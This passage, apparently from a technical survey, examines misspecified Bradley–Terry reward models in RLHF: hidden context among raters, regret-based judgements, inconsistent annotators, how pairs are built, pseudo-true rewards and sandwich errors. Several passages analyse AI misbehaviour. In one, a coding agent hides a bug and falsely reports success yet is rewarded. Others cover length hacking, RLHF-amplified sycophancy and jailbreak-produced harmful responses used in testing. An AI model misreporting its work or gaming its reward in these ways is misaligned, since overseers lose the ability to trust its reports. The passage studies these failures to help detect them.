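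Shah and colleagues prove that win probabilities can be estimated at the same rate under stochastic transitivity as under the parametric models, so giving up the Bradley–Terry form does not in itself make the error shrink more slowly. The difficulty is computing the statistically optimal estimate, which requires searching for the right order as well as the probabilities. Shah and colleagues call this non-trivial and study faster alternatives, some of which reach the optimal rate on smaller classes of models.

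This approach has two drawbacks for language models. It estimates a table for a fixed set of items, each compared with many others, so it has no built-in way to predict judgements on new responses. It also ranks the items but does not estimate the reward gaps between them, which are needed to optimize a policy with a KL penalty.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) also drops the assumption that responses have a single order, and assumes instead that the table of win probabilities has an approximately low-rank structure. In a simple example, each response has two numbers, u and v, and the log-odds that i beats j are u_i·v_j − v_i·u_j. If every v is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the points (u, v) for three responses are equally spaced on the unit circle, each response beats the next with probability 0.70, forming a cycle. This model has about twice as many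 parameters as the Bradley–Terry model but far fewer than a full table, so comparisons of some pairs still help estimate the probabilities for others. The paper gives an error analysis and an algorithm that scales to many items.

### No reward at all

The most drastic option is to use the win probabilities directly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats choosing a policy as a game between two players. Each player submits a policy, and the player whose policy gives the response a rater prefers wins. The goal is an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against any other policy.

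An equilibrium policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, always giving the highest-reward response is an equilibrium policy, because that response beats or ties every other. Maximizing reward and finding an equilibrium policy differ when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy then chooses A with probability 2/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 4/7.

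A has the best average record, winning 65% of its comparisons against 45% for C and 40% for B, so a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons would put A first. The equilibrium favours C because a policy that always chose C would beat one that always chose A 60% of the time. Neither answer is wrong, since the first maximises the average record against a particular set of rivals and the second guards against the toughest rival.

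The method needs a model that takes two responses and predicts which one wins, instead of a model that scores one response at a time. Training then has to solve a game, and simple updates may keep cycling among policies. Raheja and Pochhi point to EGPO, an extragradient method whose final policy converges to the equilibrium, so there is no need to average policies over training.

Coverage is more demanding here because the guarantee refers to every possible rival. In the example, suppose sparse data lead the developer to estimate that C beats A 45% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. A then appears to beat both other responses, so the estimated equilibrium always chooses A. This error of 0.15 in one win probability raises A's share from 29% to 100%, and the resulting policy loses to C 60% of the time.

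## Where misspecification comes from in human comparisons

A failed log-odds test shows that no reward function reproduces the win probabilities, but not why. Labels can also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and so pass the test, yet reflect something other than the reward the developer wants. To find the cause of either problem, a developer has to look at how people arrive at their answers and how those answers become training pairs.

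### Judges who want different things

Suppose 30% of judges prefer response A to response B by a reward gap of 6, and the other 70% prefer B by a gap of 1. Each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. The average gap is 0.3 · 6 − 0.7 · 1 = 1.1 in favour of A, which would correspond to a win probability of 0.75. The actual win probability is

0.3 · σ(6) + 0.7 · σ(−1) = 0.3 · 0.998 + 0.7 · 0.269 = 0.49.

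Maximum likelihood therefore puts B slightly ahead, with a gap of 0.05. More labels make that estimate more precise but do not bring it closer to the average. The logistic function flattens at large gaps, so a judge with a very strong preference affects the win probability only slightly more than one with a fairly strong preference. If the minority's gap were 60, the average would be 17.3 and the win probability would still be 0.49.

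The average gap is a debatable target. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap means that a judge answers consistently, which may reflect careful judging as much as strong feeling. Averaging gaps also assumes that one unit of reward means the same to everyone.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, including who the judge is, which instructions the judge received and what only the judge could see. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the comparisons favour leaving it out, even though the few who need the grant lose a great deal if the chatbot doesn't mention it.

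They prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. For example, if the judges above made no random errors, A would win 30% of comparisons and have the higher average reward. If the minority's gap were 1 instead of 6, A would still win 30% but have the lower average. The labels are the same in both cases, so any method gets one of them wrong. The fitted order does match the order of average rewards if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response.

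When judges compare all pairs equally often and the reward class is unrestricted, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. A synthetic problem by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much this ranking can differ from a ranking by average reward. Responses are numbers between 0 and 1. For a response below 0.8, every judge's reward is the number itself. For the rest, the reward is twice the number for half of the judges and zero for the other half. The response at 0.9 has an average reward of 0.9 but a Borda count of 0.5, the same as the response at 0.4. In the experiment, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count.

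The public dataset HH-RLHF provides a more realistic test. For about half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and for the rest they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested the models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, where the harmful response was produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

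| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The r² column comes from separate models that give each response a mean and a variance instead of a single score. It measures the share of variation in reward that the means explain, so a low value suggests hidden context. The value falls when the two kinds of label are mixed, as expected, but its level is hard to interpret. Another version of the method, with a different family of distributions, gives 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone. That version was more useful as a safeguard. When it ranked responses by a very low quantile of reward instead of the mean, it ranked the harmful response higher in 13.4% of pairs, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%.

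These variances depend on the assumed distributions as well as on the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that M-estimators, a broad class of methods that includes maximum likelihood, cannot consistently estimate how much a reward gap varies between people from anonymous labels. Pairs of labels from the same person are enough to estimate this variance.

### What anonymous labels leave undetermined

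Anonymous comparisons also cannot reveal which groups of judges exist. In one population, half the judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. In another, all six orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so single comparisons cannot distinguish them. Full rankings can, because B is never ranked top in the first population but is ranked top a third of the time in the second.

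Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and colleagues with the general result that pairwise preferences do not identify the distribution of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes a similar finding to Chidambaram and colleagues and cites it as a reason to collect three-way or otherwise richer labels.

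Disagreement is ambiguous even for a single pair of responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that judges can split evenly when they all answer at random, when half firmly prefer each response, or when they all want to abstain but have to pick one. A developer might average out the noise in the first case, personalise the system in the second and ask a better question in the third, but cannot tell from anonymous forced choices which case applies.

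Asking the same judge twice separates stable disagreement between judges from noise. In the example with gaps of 6 and −1, two different judges disagree 50% of the time, while one judge asked twice gives different answers 28% of the time. If everyone answered at random, both figures would be 50%. Asking about 40 judges twice each would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases. This assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement, since a judge who remembers the first may repeat it. An option to abstain is also necessary, because it shows directly how many judges have no preference.

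Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data built to match it. Their method measures how much win probabilities vary between judges, so it still does not show how much each judge values each response.

When there are three or more responses, hidden context can also make the Bradley–Terry model wrong. If half of the judges give A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and the other half are indifferent, A beats B with probability 0.69, and B beats C with the same probability. From these, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.83, but the true probability is 0.74. The log-odds test can detect this, although it would not show that mixed judges are the cause.

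### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

In tasks with many steps, raters often compare two short segments of behaviour. The usual model assumes that they compare the total reward collected in each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure it by the segment's regret, which adds up how much future reward each action gave up compared with the best available action. (The regret in estimation theorems compares whole policies.)

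For example, a walker starts five steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first segment has zero regret, while the second has a regret of 4 because it leaves the walker seven steps from the goal instead of three. If preferences are a logistic function of the difference in regret, 98% of raters prefer the first segment.

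Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online, who first learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned $50 at its destination, lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and usually paid a dollar or two per move. Removing participants who had not understood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average log loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for coin flips. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the observed answers. The regret model describes these judgements better, but neither model predicts them well.

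The regret model also led to better policies when preferences were scarce, though both models produced near-optimal policies with larger training sets. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, and without that batch its policies did worse than random moves. However, the participants had learned the rules and the rewards, so they could often recognise a good decision. The regret model relies on this ability, which raters may lack when they know less than the system they are judging.

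More data does not correct the error when a developer fits the wrong one of these models. If people judge by regret, the total-reward model learns how much value is lost at each step instead of the step's reward. In the walking example, it can assign 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away, although the true reward for both is −1.

Total-reward judgements between segments of equal length can fail to identify the best policy, because adding a constant to the reward of every step leaves the comparisons unchanged but can change which policy is best. For example, with a reward of +1 per step instead of −1, the walker does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences over all pairs of segments do identify the best policies.

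The choice between these models hardly matters for single chatbot answers. The two models coincide when both segments start in the same state and end the task, and actions have no random effects. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. The choice matters more when raters judge one turn of a conversation or an agent's unfinished work, because they may consider what is likely to happen next.

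### Answers that may not record a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to question whether raters have a stable preference to report. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Later studies found that adding a "don't know" option changes the distribution of answers considerably. Others found that people may choose one option over another but rate the second higher, which suggests that they partly construct a preference when asked.

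PRISM and PluriHarms are two datasets in which people rated items from 0 to 100. When the same annotator rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency. By the paper's assessment, one prompt was more harmful than the other in 392 of the 673 pairs, so different ratings were appropriate. Among the 281 pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

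The errors may not cancel out, which is more worrying for a reward model. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

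The evidence concerns ratings, so it does not carry over directly to comparisons. A rater who is 30 points more generous on one day than another may prefer the same response on both days. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two formats for aesthetic judgements. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one at a time.

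Theory gives no general reason to expect comparisons to be better than ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives better guarantees for comparisons when ratings are strongly biased, but the advantage disappears when ratings and comparisons are equally biased and uncertain. The case for comparisons therefore depends on whether people are less biased when comparing than when rating.

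If some labels are pure guesses, the estimated reward gaps between responses shrink. Suppose 30% of labels are coin flips. A win probability of 0.90 becomes 0.78, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27. A probability of 0.60 becomes 0.57, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.28. With more data, we can still tell which response in each pair is better, but the Bradley–Terry model no longer holds exactly because the gaps shrink by different proportions. If people without an opinion tend to pick the first response or the more familiar wording, the reward model also learns that tendency as the data grows.

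Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain raters' inconsistent answers, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. The cause matters because each has a different remedy. Screening can remove careless raters, and an option to abstain helps those with no opinion. Some raters may instead understand "helpful" as "informative" and others as "emotionally supportive". Both groups can be consistent, so repeating the question does not reveal the problem, and the developer has to ask raters how they understood the instructions.

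### What judges miss and what they favour

A judge can also hold a clear, stable preference that rests on incomplete information. For example, suppose a coding agent's report of success is worth 3 if the fix works and −3 if the agent has only hidden the bug, while an honest report of failure is worth 0. The judge sees only the message and believes that 80% of success reports are true, so a success report has an expected value of 0.8 · 3 − 0.2 · 3 = 1.8. The judge then prefers it to the honest report 86% of the time, even when the agent has hidden the bug.

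These labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, and collecting more of them only confirms the score of 1.8. Training then rewards hidden bugs as much as real fixes. If hiding a bug is easier than fixing it, the true share of honest success reports may fall well below 80% while the reward model still reflects the old figure. To detect this, the developer needs people who have run the code to judge at least a sample of cases.

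Preferences for length, confidence or agreement with the user can be just as hard to detect. If judges add 0.5 to the reward of any long answer, a long answer beats an equally good short one 62% of the time. The log-odds still add up, because judges compare answers consistently by true reward plus this bonus. Predictions on held-out labels are accurate, and even the residuals by length show no pattern, because the reward model has learned the bias correctly.

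A small bias can have a large effect on the final policy. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, giving a long answer 0.5 more reward than an equally good short one multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by e^5, or about 148. Raheja and Pochhi attribute "length hacking", in which a policy raises its score by writing more, to a biased reward model combined with too little regularisation.

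Controlled edits are a better check than more ordinary labels. The developer can show judges one answer at two lengths, the same claims in a confident and a cautious tone, or the same assessment with and without a sentence that agrees with the user. Someone still has to decide which version is better. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, so edits for length should add words without adding useful content.

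### How developers build the pairs

Developers can introduce misspecification even when every judge answers accurately. In best-of-N data, both responses in a pair usually come from the same batch. If the judge always recognises the better response, that response wins every time the pair appears, with probability 1, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce with any finite reward gap. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model generally fails for this kind of data, and that the fitted rewards depend on the limits of the reward class.

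Drawing the rejected response independently restores the Bradley–Terry form, but for a given N the reward gap between two responses then depends only on their percentiles, not on how much better one is. If the developer switches to a model that produces more middling responses, the gaps change even though people's preferences stay the same.

Pukdee and colleagues use this effect to improve accuracy. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, sampling more low-scoring responses helped the reward model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, while sampling more high-scoring responses made it worse.

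Replacing several votes with a single majority label changes what the reward model learns. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. In the three-response cycle from the previous section, fitting all the votes puts A first. After majority voting, each response has one win and one loss, so all three get the same reward.

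Near-duplicate responses can also change the ranking. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, so A ranks first. The developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Everyone prefers B to C, and the same 60% prefer A to both. If judges compare all pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 70% because it always beats C. B moves ahead of A, although nobody has changed their opinion of either. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce many versions of one answer, so the number of versions in the data may reflect sampling more than human preferences.

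The standard DPO loss cannot use ties because it needs a winner and a loser, as *TODO* (2024), a paper on three-way preference labels, points out. Suppose 45% of judges choose A, 15% choose B and 40% call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves A with 75% of the labels and a reward gap of 1.10. If judges must choose and the undecided ones pick at random, A gets 65% and the gap is 0.62. A ranks first in both cases, but a policy trained with a KL penalty would treat them differently. Knox and colleagues keep ties and count each one as half a win for each side, but they exclude "can't tell" answers.

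Dropping ties also gives some annotators more influence than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, so an annotator at the top of that range would lose about a quarter of their labels. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, and the paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. If that is right, telling annotators when to call a tie may be better than discarding ties afterwards.

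When a language model judges the comparisons, the reward model learns the judge's preferences. If the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, a 55% human preference and a 95% one become the same label, and repeating the question adds no information. Collecting more AI labels brings the reward model closer to the judge's verdicts, even where people disagree with them. Human labels on a random sample of the same pairs can show where the two differ.

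The table lists each source of misspecification with the data that would help to reveal it.

| Source | Assumption it breaks | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Different people or hidden context | All judges share one reward | Repeated labels from the same judge; rankings of three or more responses |
| Judging by regret | Judges compare total reward | Segments with equal total reward but different starting or final states |
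| Unstable or constructed answers | A label records a stable preference | The same question asked later or in other words, with an option to abstain |
| Unseen behaviour | Judges know what the system did | New judgements after someone has inspected the outcome |
| Preference for length, confidence or agreement | The judged reward is the true reward | Controlled edits that change only that feature |
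| Best-of-N pairs | Win probabilities reflect the size of the true reward gap | Direct comparisons of independently drawn responses, with several judges per pair |
| Majority labels | Labels keep the strength of preferences | The individual votes |
| Near-duplicate responses | The choice of candidates does not affect the fitted order | Refits with near-duplicates merged or removed |
| Dropped ties | The remaining labels represent all judgements | The original answers, including ties and "can't tell" |
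| AI judges | Labels express human preferences | Human labels on a random sample of the same pairs |

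## What maximum likelihood estimates when the model is wrong

Maximum likelihood returns a reward for every response whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, and these rewards usually converge as comparisons accumulate. If the model is wrong, they converge to the pseudo-true reward, which depends on the raters' preferences and also on which pairs the developer asked them to compare.

### The closest fit

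Let w_ij be the share of comparisons between responses i and j, and let p_ij be the true probability that i wins. A reward function r predicts the probability q_ij = σ(r_i − r_j). In a proof in their appendix, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, split the expected loss per comparison into two parts:

expected loss = sum over pairs of w_ij · h(p_ij) + sum over pairs of w_ij · KL(p_ij ‖ q_ij).

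Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a label, and KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The first sum is label noise, which is the same for every reward function. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore minimises the second sum, and the minimiser is the pseudo-true reward. The projection view of direct preference optimization applies the same result to implicit rewards.

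The shares w_ij affect the estimate only if no reward function in the class reproduces every p_ij, because the fit must then trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. The minimiser is unique up to an additive constant if each response has its own reward, the comparison graph is connected, and no compared pair is unanimous, but a neural network may have several minimisers.

### Predicted wins equal actual wins

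The derivative of KL(p_ij ‖ q_ij) with respect to r_i is simply q_ij − p_ij. Setting the derivative of the whole sum to zero gives one balance equation per response:

sum over j of w_ij · q_ij = sum over j of w_ij · p_ij.

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts i will win, and the right side is the share that i does win. Only these totals have to match, so a response may win far more often than predicted against one rival as long as it wins less often than predicted against others. Adding up the equations for a group of responses cancels the comparisons within the group, so the group's total predicted wins against all other responses also match its actual wins.

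A linear reward has one balance equation per feature instead of one per response, so its residuals are uncorrelated with every feature in the model. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) gives the general form of this result for exponential families, a broad class of models that includes the normal distribution. In these families, the fitted model matches the true averages of certain statistics even when everything else about it is wrong.

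### An example with three responses

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, A beats C with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.9. Raters compare all three pairs equally often. Writing a, b and c for the rewards, the balance equations for A and B are

σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2,

σ(b − a) + σ(b − c) = 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

The equation for C follows from these two. Solving them numerically, with the rewards summing to zero, gives a = 0.29, b = 0.44 and c = −0.73.

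| Pair | True win probability | Fitted win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.464 |
| A over C | 0.600 | 0.736 |
| B over C | 0.900 | 0.764 |

The fit puts B about 0.15 above A, although raters prefer A to both B and C. B comes first because it beats C so often that it wins more comparisons in total than A. Every fitted probability is off by 0.136. The errors are the same size because each response appears in only two pairs, and its two errors must cancel.

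The fitted ranking can change with how often raters compare B with C, even if their preferences stay the same. If that pair is w times as common as each of the others, the fit ranks B first when w is above 0.5 and A first when w is below 0.5. The ranking switches where A and B have equal fitted rewards. A's equation is then 0.5 + σ(a − c) = 1.2, so A and B each beat C with a fitted probability of 0.7. B's equation becomes 0.5 + 0.7w = 0.4 + 0.9w, which holds only at w = 0.5.

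It is hard to tell from the held-out loss how fragile this order is. With equal sampling, the expected loss is 0.6047 for the best fit and 0.6059 for the best fit that ties A with B. The log-odds test from the section on the Bradley–Terry assumption gives a much clearer warning, because the log-odds around this triple are 2.2 away from adding up as the model requires.

### The link to Borda counts

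The balance equations also explain the result from the previous section that, when raters compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks responses by Borda count (the average probability of beating a rival). In the example the counts are 0.65 for B, 0.60 for A and 0.25 for C. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give assumes that the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from one distribution D. The balance equation for response i then becomes

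Borda count of i = sum over j of D_j · σ(r_i − r_j).

The right side is the same increasing function of r_i for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward. Zermelo derived the identity, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

If a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, A's Borda count in the three-response example exceeds B's by 0.1·D_A + 0.1·D_B − 0.3·D_C. This difference is positive when C makes up less than a quarter of the responses. A would therefore rank first for a developer whose model rarely produces C, but B would rank first for one who samples the three responses equally.

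The equivalence can fail if the developer chooses pairs in some other way. Suppose raters compare B with C 0.6 times as often as each other pair. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 58.75%, yet the fit still ranks B first. More than half of B's comparisons are against A, so B faces stronger opposition, and the fit adjusts for that.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, which some developers may want. With an unrestricted reward, Borda also guarantees that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. This guarantee can fail when the reward class is restricted. Halpern and colleagues credit Ge and colleagues with proving that a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference.

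Suppose, for example, that three answers have 100, 110 and 200 words, and length is the only feature. From best to worst, 80% of raters rank them 200, 100, 110, and the other 20% rank them 100, 110, 200. Every rater prefers the 100-word answer to the 110-word one. But the comparisons with the 200-word answer involve a much larger difference in length, so they make the weight on length positive, and the fit ranks the 110-word answer above the 100-word one.

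### Standard errors that still work

Convergence survives misspecification. Under standard regularity conditions the estimate approaches the pseudo-true reward, and its error is approximately normal and shrinks like 1/√n. The usual formula for the size of that error is no longer right, however. Huber derived the correct limit in 1967, and White's 1982 paper on misspecified models made it a standard tool. The covariance of the estimate is approximately

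H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. As *Mind the second gap* (2026), a paper on signal analysis, explains, the "bread" H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the pseudo-true point, and the "meat" J is the covariance of its gradient. For comparisons, let u be the vector with 1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. If the developer draws pairs at random,

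H = sum over pairs of w · q(1 − q) · uuᵀ,

J = sum over pairs of w · [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²] · uuᵀ.

The expression for H matches the one in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) up to sign and scaling. If the model is right, p = q, so J equals H and the sandwich reduces to the usual H⁻¹/n, as *Variational bagging* (2025) notes for likelihood models in general.

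The table applies both formulas to the three-response example with equal sampling. Dividing an entry in the last two columns by the total number of comparisons gives the variance.

| Reward gap | Pseudo-true value | Usual variance × n | Sandwich variance × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 0.15 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| A minus C | 1.03 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| B minus C | 1.17 | 10.4 | 8.6 |

The usual formula can understate or overstate the uncertainty, but it is almost exactly right for the gap between A and B, which decides the ranking. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for B minus A runs from 0.09 to 0.20. The developer can therefore be very confident that B has the higher pseudo-true reward, even though raters prefer A. These formulas rely on the comparisons being independent, so if each rater judges many pairs, the developer should compute J from each rater's summed gradients.

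### Confidence sets that miss the true reward

A sandwich interval is a valid confidence interval for the pseudo-true reward. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the general point that such an interval doesn't establish whether the pseudo-true value is the quantity the analyst wanted.

In the length example from the section on reward classes, the true gap is 1 on technical questions and −1 on casual ones, but the model's single weight for length converges to 0.57 for both. With 50 comparisons, a typical 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.15 and includes the true gap for technical questions. With 10,000 comparisons, it runs from 0.53 to 0.61 and includes neither true gap. More data of the same kind makes the interval less likely to include a true gap, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

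The single weight matches the overall win rate exactly, so J equals H and the sandwich formula gives the same standard error as the usual one. A developer who compared the two to check the model would not detect that it is wrong.

The failure also affects methods that use confidence sets to choose a policy. For example, the proof of pessimism's regret bound requires the true reward to lie in the set, so it no longer applies once the set has shrunk around the pseudo-true reward.

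### A counterexample about sycophancy

The fitted reward can even reverse the direction of a bias in the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward class is unrestricted, this average equals the mean fitted reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. When this difference is positive, a small amount of training on the reward increases sycophancy.

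Their counterexample has four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Share of samples | Stance | Chance of beating c | Chance of beating d | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | Agrees | 0.414 | 0.126 | −0.274 |
| b | 50% | Agrees | 0.356 | 0.980 | 0.024 |
| c | 30% | Corrects | – | 0.056 | 0.145 |
| d | 10% | Corrects | 0.944 | – | −0.281 |

In the remaining pair, a beats b 49.1% of the time. The average log-odds in favour of agreement is 0.316, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.066. No scalar reward can fit these preferences well, because b usually beats d, d usually beats c and c usually beats b.

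The two measures disagree because of b's near-certain win over d. A probability of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.9, enough to outweigh three losses. In the balance equations, the same result counts as only 0.98 of a win. Agreeing responses win 48.4% of the mixed comparisons, and the fit has to reproduce that share, so it slightly disfavors them.

In this case the wrong model happens to work against sycophancy, but that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If c and d were the agreeing responses, the log-odds would favour correction while the fitted reward would favour agreement.

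Shapira and colleagues also prove that a strong enough bias keeps its sign. Let ε be the average error in the fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose all true and fitted probabilities on those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

gap in mean reward ≥ average log-odds − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

If the probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and the average error is 0.03, the theorem applies when the average log-odds is above 0.19. In the counterexample, δ is 0.02 and ε is about 0.17, so the average log-odds would have to be nearly 9.

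They measured the reward gap directly. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of N responses made sycophancy more common as N grew, and on the others it made sycophancy less common. This supports the link from reward to behaviour, but it doesn't show how often misspecification reverses a bias, because they didn't estimate the human win probabilities. They also used different instructions to generate the two groups of responses, so part of the gap may reflect style.

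A least-squares fit to the log-odds would have kept the sign. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its scores by this fit, which exists even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If the fit weights each pair by how often it occurs, the gap in the counterexample is exactly 0.316. In the three-response example, the unweighted version still puts B first, by 0.33 instead of 0.15. Least squares gives lopsided pairs more influence than maximum likelihood does, and it needs estimates of the log-odds, with win probabilities kept away from 0 and 1. Neither fit is correct in general, since no reward reproduces the preferences.

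### Reweighting towards the current policy

If the pseudo-true reward depends on which pairs raters compare, a developer can choose better weights for the comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes that raters compare responses from the initial model, while training needs rewards for responses from the current policy. When the preference model is misspecified, these two distributions of responses generally have different pseudo-true rewards.

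They correct this by multiplying the loss for each comparison by

[π(y|x) · π(y′|x)] / [π₁(y|x) · π₁(y′|x)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ the initial model. The average weighted loss then equals the loss on pairs drawn from the current policy, so the developer needs no new labels. The method alternates between refitting the reward and training the policy.

In the three-response example, suppose the initial model produces A, B and C equally often, and the developer trains a policy on the first fit with a KL penalty of strength 1. The policy gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.46 and C 0.14. Because C's probability is now below a quarter, the reweighted fit ranks A first, with a reward 0.18 higher than B's. This order agrees with the direct comparison, but the fitted model predicts that A beats B 54.5% of the time, and the true rate is 60%.

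The theorem by Ackermann and colleagues guarantees that the reweighted fit approaches the best available loss under the current policy. The error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, W, so offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. W can be very large for language models. The 100-token response in the section on coverage had a density ratio of about 13,800, so a pair of such responses has a weight of about 190 million.

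In their language-model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, among other adjustments. This turns a weight of 190 million into 1.02, so the comparisons were almost equally weighted. The results therefore provide little evidence about the exact correction in the theorem.

The new method still outperformed standard training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. When an existing reward model supplied the training labels and judged the summaries, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while the new method won 71.4% with two stages and 73.6% with three. When GPT-4.1 nano did both, the figures were 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%.

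Much of the gain came from another change, which was to penalise distance from the latest policy at each stage instead of distance from the initial model. In a separate run, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. A toy experiment with unflattened weights and a reward network of only four hidden units is a cleaner test of the theory. In that experiment, three rounds of reweighting came close to the best policy, while standard training stalled.

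Reweighting mainly helps when the reward class is too small, though it can also give a more relevant compromise when no scalar reward can represent the preferences. It can't add a missing feature. In the length example, every comparison pairs a long answer with a short one. If the initial model produces long answers equally often on both topics, all comparisons get the same weight and the pseudo-true gap stays at 0.57. Reweighting also doesn't help when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model but reflect a biased reward, such as one with a bonus for length, because the biased reward is then the best fit under any weights.

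Halpern and colleagues describe another use of weights, which Procaccia and colleagues proposed for near-duplicate responses. A response gets more weight when more of the response space is closer to it than to any other response, so responses in a crowded region count for less. With a small regularisation term, adding a near-duplicate then barely changes the fitted rewards.

The guarantee assumes that win probabilities change smoothly with the response, so raters must be nearly indifferent between near-duplicates. The paraphrase example from the previous section violates this assumption, because everyone preferred B to its clumsier paraphrase C. B still ranks first when A gets half the weight and B and C get a quarter each.

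### Less variance around the same target

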